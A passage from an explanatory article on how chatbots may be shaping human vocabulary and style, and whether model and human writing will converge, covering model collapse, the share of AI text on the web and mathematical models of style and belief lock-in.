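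People may also have learned the words from colleagues or from articles that a chatbot helped to write. In an interview published by Worldcrunch, Yakura suggests that people who use ChatGPT at work pass its vocabulary on to friends who don't. This would still be an indirect effect of chat models. The podcasts don't show whether speakers picked up the words directly or indirectly. The experiment shows that direct influence is possible, but not how much of the rise it explains.

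### Grammar, accent and the variety of speech

The podcast studies measured how often people use particular words, which is a small part of how people talk. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, the sociologist James Evans, who wasn't involved in the research, considers word counts the right method for now. The article adds that researchers may also need to look at sentence structure and how people present ideas.

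The closest evidence on grammar comes from typed conversations. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined how far people and ChatGPT adapt to each other, using real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One measure covers nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and negatives:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, if the previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

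If people use a negative in 30% of their replies overall, but in 38% of their replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.08. Blevins found roughly this score for negatives in English.

People's score with ChatGPT averaged 0.035 across all nine kinds. Scores in two collections of conversations between people were between 0.020 and 0.036. ChatGPT's score was 0.068, so it adapted to people about twice as much as they adapted to it. The chatbot in Yakura and colleagues' experiment was unusual because it had instructions never to copy the other person's word.

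People seem to match a chatbot's function words about as much as they match another person's. The matching didn't consistently increase as a conversation went on. These findings don't show whether any of it lasts after the chat ends, or whether people then speak differently.

Some people think the changes go beyond vocabulary. In Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026), professionals say they have noticed chatbot-style compliments and terse, prompt-like commands in their own communication. These are anecdotes, and people who have read about the effect may be more likely to notice it. The podcast studies can't detect a change in accent, because they use transcripts, which don't record pronunciation.

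There is also no direct evidence that speech has become less varied. Axios reports that AI pushes people to speak and write in a more standardised way, but the University of Southern California study it describes covered only written text.

A rise in favoured words doesn't settle the question, because it can make speech more varied. Suppose people say "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5% of the time. The probability that two random choices match is 0.905 (0.95² + 0.05²). If the share of "delve" rises to 7%, this probability falls to 0.870. The choice between the two words would become less varied than at the start only if the share of "delve" rose above 95%.

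## Will models and human writing keep drawing closer together?

They could, because models learn from text on the web, people pick up habits from what models write, and developers train the next models on a web that contains both. But there is better evidence for each of these steps than for the whole cycle, and the cycle doesn't have to make all writing uniform. The outcome depends largely on how much human writing developers keep in the training data and how firmly people hold on to their own styles.

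### The links in the loop

Chat models already supply much of the text that future models could learn from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of the pages web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center's figure was 10%. Pew counted only the English pages that its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues covered all languages, corrected for detector errors and left out pages with very little text.

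The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, those that other well-linked sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central, so how much of this text a model is trained on depends on which pages its developers choose. Quality filters may not remove it, since Dolma 3's filter favours pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

The evidence that people adopt what they read is weaker, since most of the words that models favour are still rare in speech, and some of the increases in their use on podcasts did not last.

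It is also unclear whether meaning or form is converging. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that websites' content became more alike in meaning as the share of AI text rose, but found no significant evidence that their style became less varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in programming, where people's submissions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, with no comparable narrowing in meaning. The results may differ simply because one study examined web pages and the other examined code.

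### How a rare opening disappears

Even if people never imitated chatbots, models could lose variety by training on one another's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first. After enough generations of models, the output may vary much less and have little in common with the original data.

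Suppose a model learns from ten letters written by people, of which six open with "Dear", three with "Hi" and one with "Hello there", and it uses the openings in the same proportions. It then writes ten letters, a second model learns in the same way from only those, and so on. The first model's ten letters have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no "Hello there". If that happens, the second model gives this opening a probability of zero, and so does every later model. The chance that the opening has disappeared rises to 51% after the second model's letters and 60% after the third's.

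If this continues, a single opening eventually takes over. If we repeated the experiment many times, the winner would be "Dear" in 60% of the chains of models, "Hi" in 30% and "Hello there" in 10%. The average proportions would therefore stay the same, even though each chain lost all its variety. This kind of collapse removes variety but has no built-in tendency towards the most common choice.

Variety disappears more slowly when each model learns from more data. Two letters from a new model can open differently only if they copy different letters in its sample. With ten letters in the sample, this happens 90% of the time, so the chance that two letters open differently falls by a tenth each round. With a thousand letters, it falls by only a thousandth. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a paper arguing that many people misunderstand model collapse, calculate that under this simple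 theory humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare text can disappear much sooner. If one letter in 10,000 has a certain opening, a sample of a thousand letters will miss it 90% of the time.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125M. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When each new model was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

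Their method probably exaggerated the loss of variety. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities. The models therefore learned from text already less varied than their predecessors' distributions.

### What changes when developers keep the human text

Developers keep the old web text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the training data in each generation and adding to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, and had each model write as many stories as the original collection contained. When the next model learned only from the new stories, its loss on stories like the originals rose from generation to generation. When it learned from the original stories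 and all the generated ones, the loss stayed the same or fell.

Models still got worse, though more slowly, when they learned from an equally large collection that contained only the latest model's stories, so having more data doesn't explain the difference. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original stories, rather than of keeping human writing in particular.

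The letter example shows why this helps. The table gives the average probability that two letters from the same model open the same way. For letters written by people, that probability is 0.46.

| Round | Learns from the newest ten letters | Learns from all letters so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.54 |

In round i, the new letters make up 1/i of the collection, so their random errors add variance in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, which explains the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). If each model learned only from the newest letters, every round would add about as much error as the one before.

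*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this reply. It concludes that model-generated data in a training set keeps doing harm unless its share shrinks towards zero. But it compares training sets of the same size, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. Both results can be true, because successive models can stop getting worse and still be worse than a model trained only on human text.

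Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. They expect models to avoid a catastrophic rise in loss, but they also expect some rare data to disappear, and they don't know how much. For example, in an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses, even though the original photographs of faces were kept in the training data.

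### Realistic mixtures and filters

The kind of model-generated text matters as much as the amount. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on several kinds of English text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style text did worse. A model had written it from outlines based on web pages, so it probably preserved less of what people had written. The study covered only one generation, so it can't show whether errors would build up.

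Smaller studies are less encouraging. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024), a model with 124 million parameters predicted human text less well as the share of synthetic training data rose. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an extreme case in medical text, where the vocabulary fell from 3,611 words to 62 over a few generations when the training data included no real reports. Mixing in real reports made the results much more stable.

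Developers often don't know which pages a person wrote. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector to give probable human text more weight in training, which prevented collapse in two small models. *No Model Required* (2026) selects texts by an estimate of how unpredictable their wording is, which preserved variety better than selecting them by the model's own probabilities. It also cites a study in which filtering for grammatical acceptability made collapse worse. None of these filters can remove chatbot habits that people have adopted in their own writing.

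Chatbots that search the web can also start giving less varied answers without any new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a chatbot that retrieves documents that were based on its own earlier answers. Its answers began to converge after it retrieved just one such document, and it cited these documents more often than the originals.

### When people adopt a model's style

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of the human half of the loop. Each author has a preferred style r, and the language model has a style q. Both are lists of probabilities, such as how often a letter opens with "Dear". Over time, the author's actual style p settles at

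p = (1 − λ) × r + λ × q

where λ is the strength of the pull towards the language model, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Suppose Ann prefers to open 90% of her letters with "Dear" and Ben 30%, and λ is 0.5 for both. The table shows how often each ends up using "Dear" with different kinds of language model.

| Language model | Ann | Ben | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
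| Shared, always writes "Dear" | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained on their letters | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| Half personalised | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Fully personalised | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared model changes the point Ann and Ben move toward, but the gap between them shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size with or without retraining. With personalised models, it shrinks to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times its original size, where ρ is the share of the feedback that comes from the author's own writing. So some variety remains as long as people have different preferences and don't give them up completely, and personalisation preserves more of it.

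Thejaswi and colleagues ran simulations with 100 authors, whose styles differed by an average of 0.057 without personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation. The researchers chose the settings for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts.

They also consider why people might conform more than is good for the group. Suppose sounding like the model is worth 1.5 to each writer, standing out from others is worth 1, and abandoning one's own style carries a penalty of 0.5. Each writer then does best with a λ of 0.5. But Ann's distinctive style also makes Ben's stand out, and she has no reason to consider this benefit to him. The group would do best with no conformity, which would give four times as much variety, measured by squared differences. If nobody valued standing out, the same convergence would be harmless standardisation.

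The theory's most important assumption may be that preferred styles never change. Someone who learned to write mainly from chatbot text might have no earlier style to hold on to. The theory also leaves out colleagues, books and everything else that shapes how people write.

### When a model repeats people's beliefs back to them

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar loop for beliefs. In its theory, each user estimates an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. A language model combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence. But the report already includes the user's own belief, so each user counts their own evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The model then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

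If the model gives each of n users' beliefs a weight of a, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of b, then confidence grows by a factor of n × a × b on each trip around the loop. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if that factor is above 1, while everyone eventually reaches the truth if it is below 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 push it past 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

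They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, not in the middle. But simulated people may be more easily led than real ones.

Their evidence from real users comes from 838,000 conversations on a site that offered free access to ChatGPT. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

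A loop of this kind could cause such declines, but so could other changes in how people used each version, and the researchers say they don't know the cause. The study measured what people wrote about, so it provides little evidence of whether their style changed.

### What could keep writing varied

Writers may avoid words that readers associate with chatbots, which is one possible reason "delve" has become less common in research papers. But avoiding one word won't necessarily bring back the variety that people's writing had before.

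Developers can change their models' habits much faster than a population changes its language. For example, em dashes almost disappeared between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But not every new model has moved closer to human writing. Developers could also aim for human levels of variety, which Skobelev and colleagues achieved for survey answers by fine-tuning models on enough human responses.

Personalisation works well in theory, but telling models to preserve an author's voice only partly worked in van Nuenen's experiment. Qiu and colleagues add that a personalised chatbot could still reinforce each user's existing beliefs, so people would stay different from one another but each might become more fixed in their views.

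People also use language to show which groups they belong to. Research on how speakers adjust to each other covers how they move away from the other person's speech as well as towards it. In Thejaswi and colleagues' theory, authors can value being different, but they can't deliberately move away from the model's style. If a group did so, the gap between its members and everyone else could grow. The theory only assumes a value for the strength of this force in writing with chatbots, so experiments would need to measure it.

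Some experiments suggest that mixing people and models makes writing more varied. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories passed through networks of people, models or both. The stories in AI-only networks started out the most varied but became less so, while those in mixed networks gained variety and ended up the most varied. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), where people and models weren't mixed, human stories started out more varied than AI stories but lost some variety over two revisions, while AI stories gained a little. So reworking one another's texts can make people's writing more alike even without a model.

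### Where people and models might meet

The letter example suggests that if models learned only from people's current writing, the models and the writing would both settle at the average of people's preferred styles. Ann and Ben's retrained model ends up opening 60% of letters with "Dear", however often it did so at first. But Thejaswi and colleagues leave out post-training, which gives each new chat model a style of its own.

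Suppose that after each round of retraining, developers move the model halfway from what it has learned towards always writing "Dear". With λ still at 0.5, the model settles at using "Dear" 87% of the time, Ann at 88% and Ben at 58%. Ann and Ben now average 73%, above the 60% they would choose without a model, because they keep learning from a model that developers shift after each retraining.

Chat models differ from the human average, using more nominalisations and longer words than people do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that the models that moved essays about self-driving cars away from human writing also roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language in them. If people adopted these habits, their writing would move closer to the models' writing and further from the old human average.

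The direction depends on what developers aim for. If they used post-training to move the model halfway back towards 60% each time, Ann and Ben's average would return to 60%, but the gap between them would still be only 30 points.
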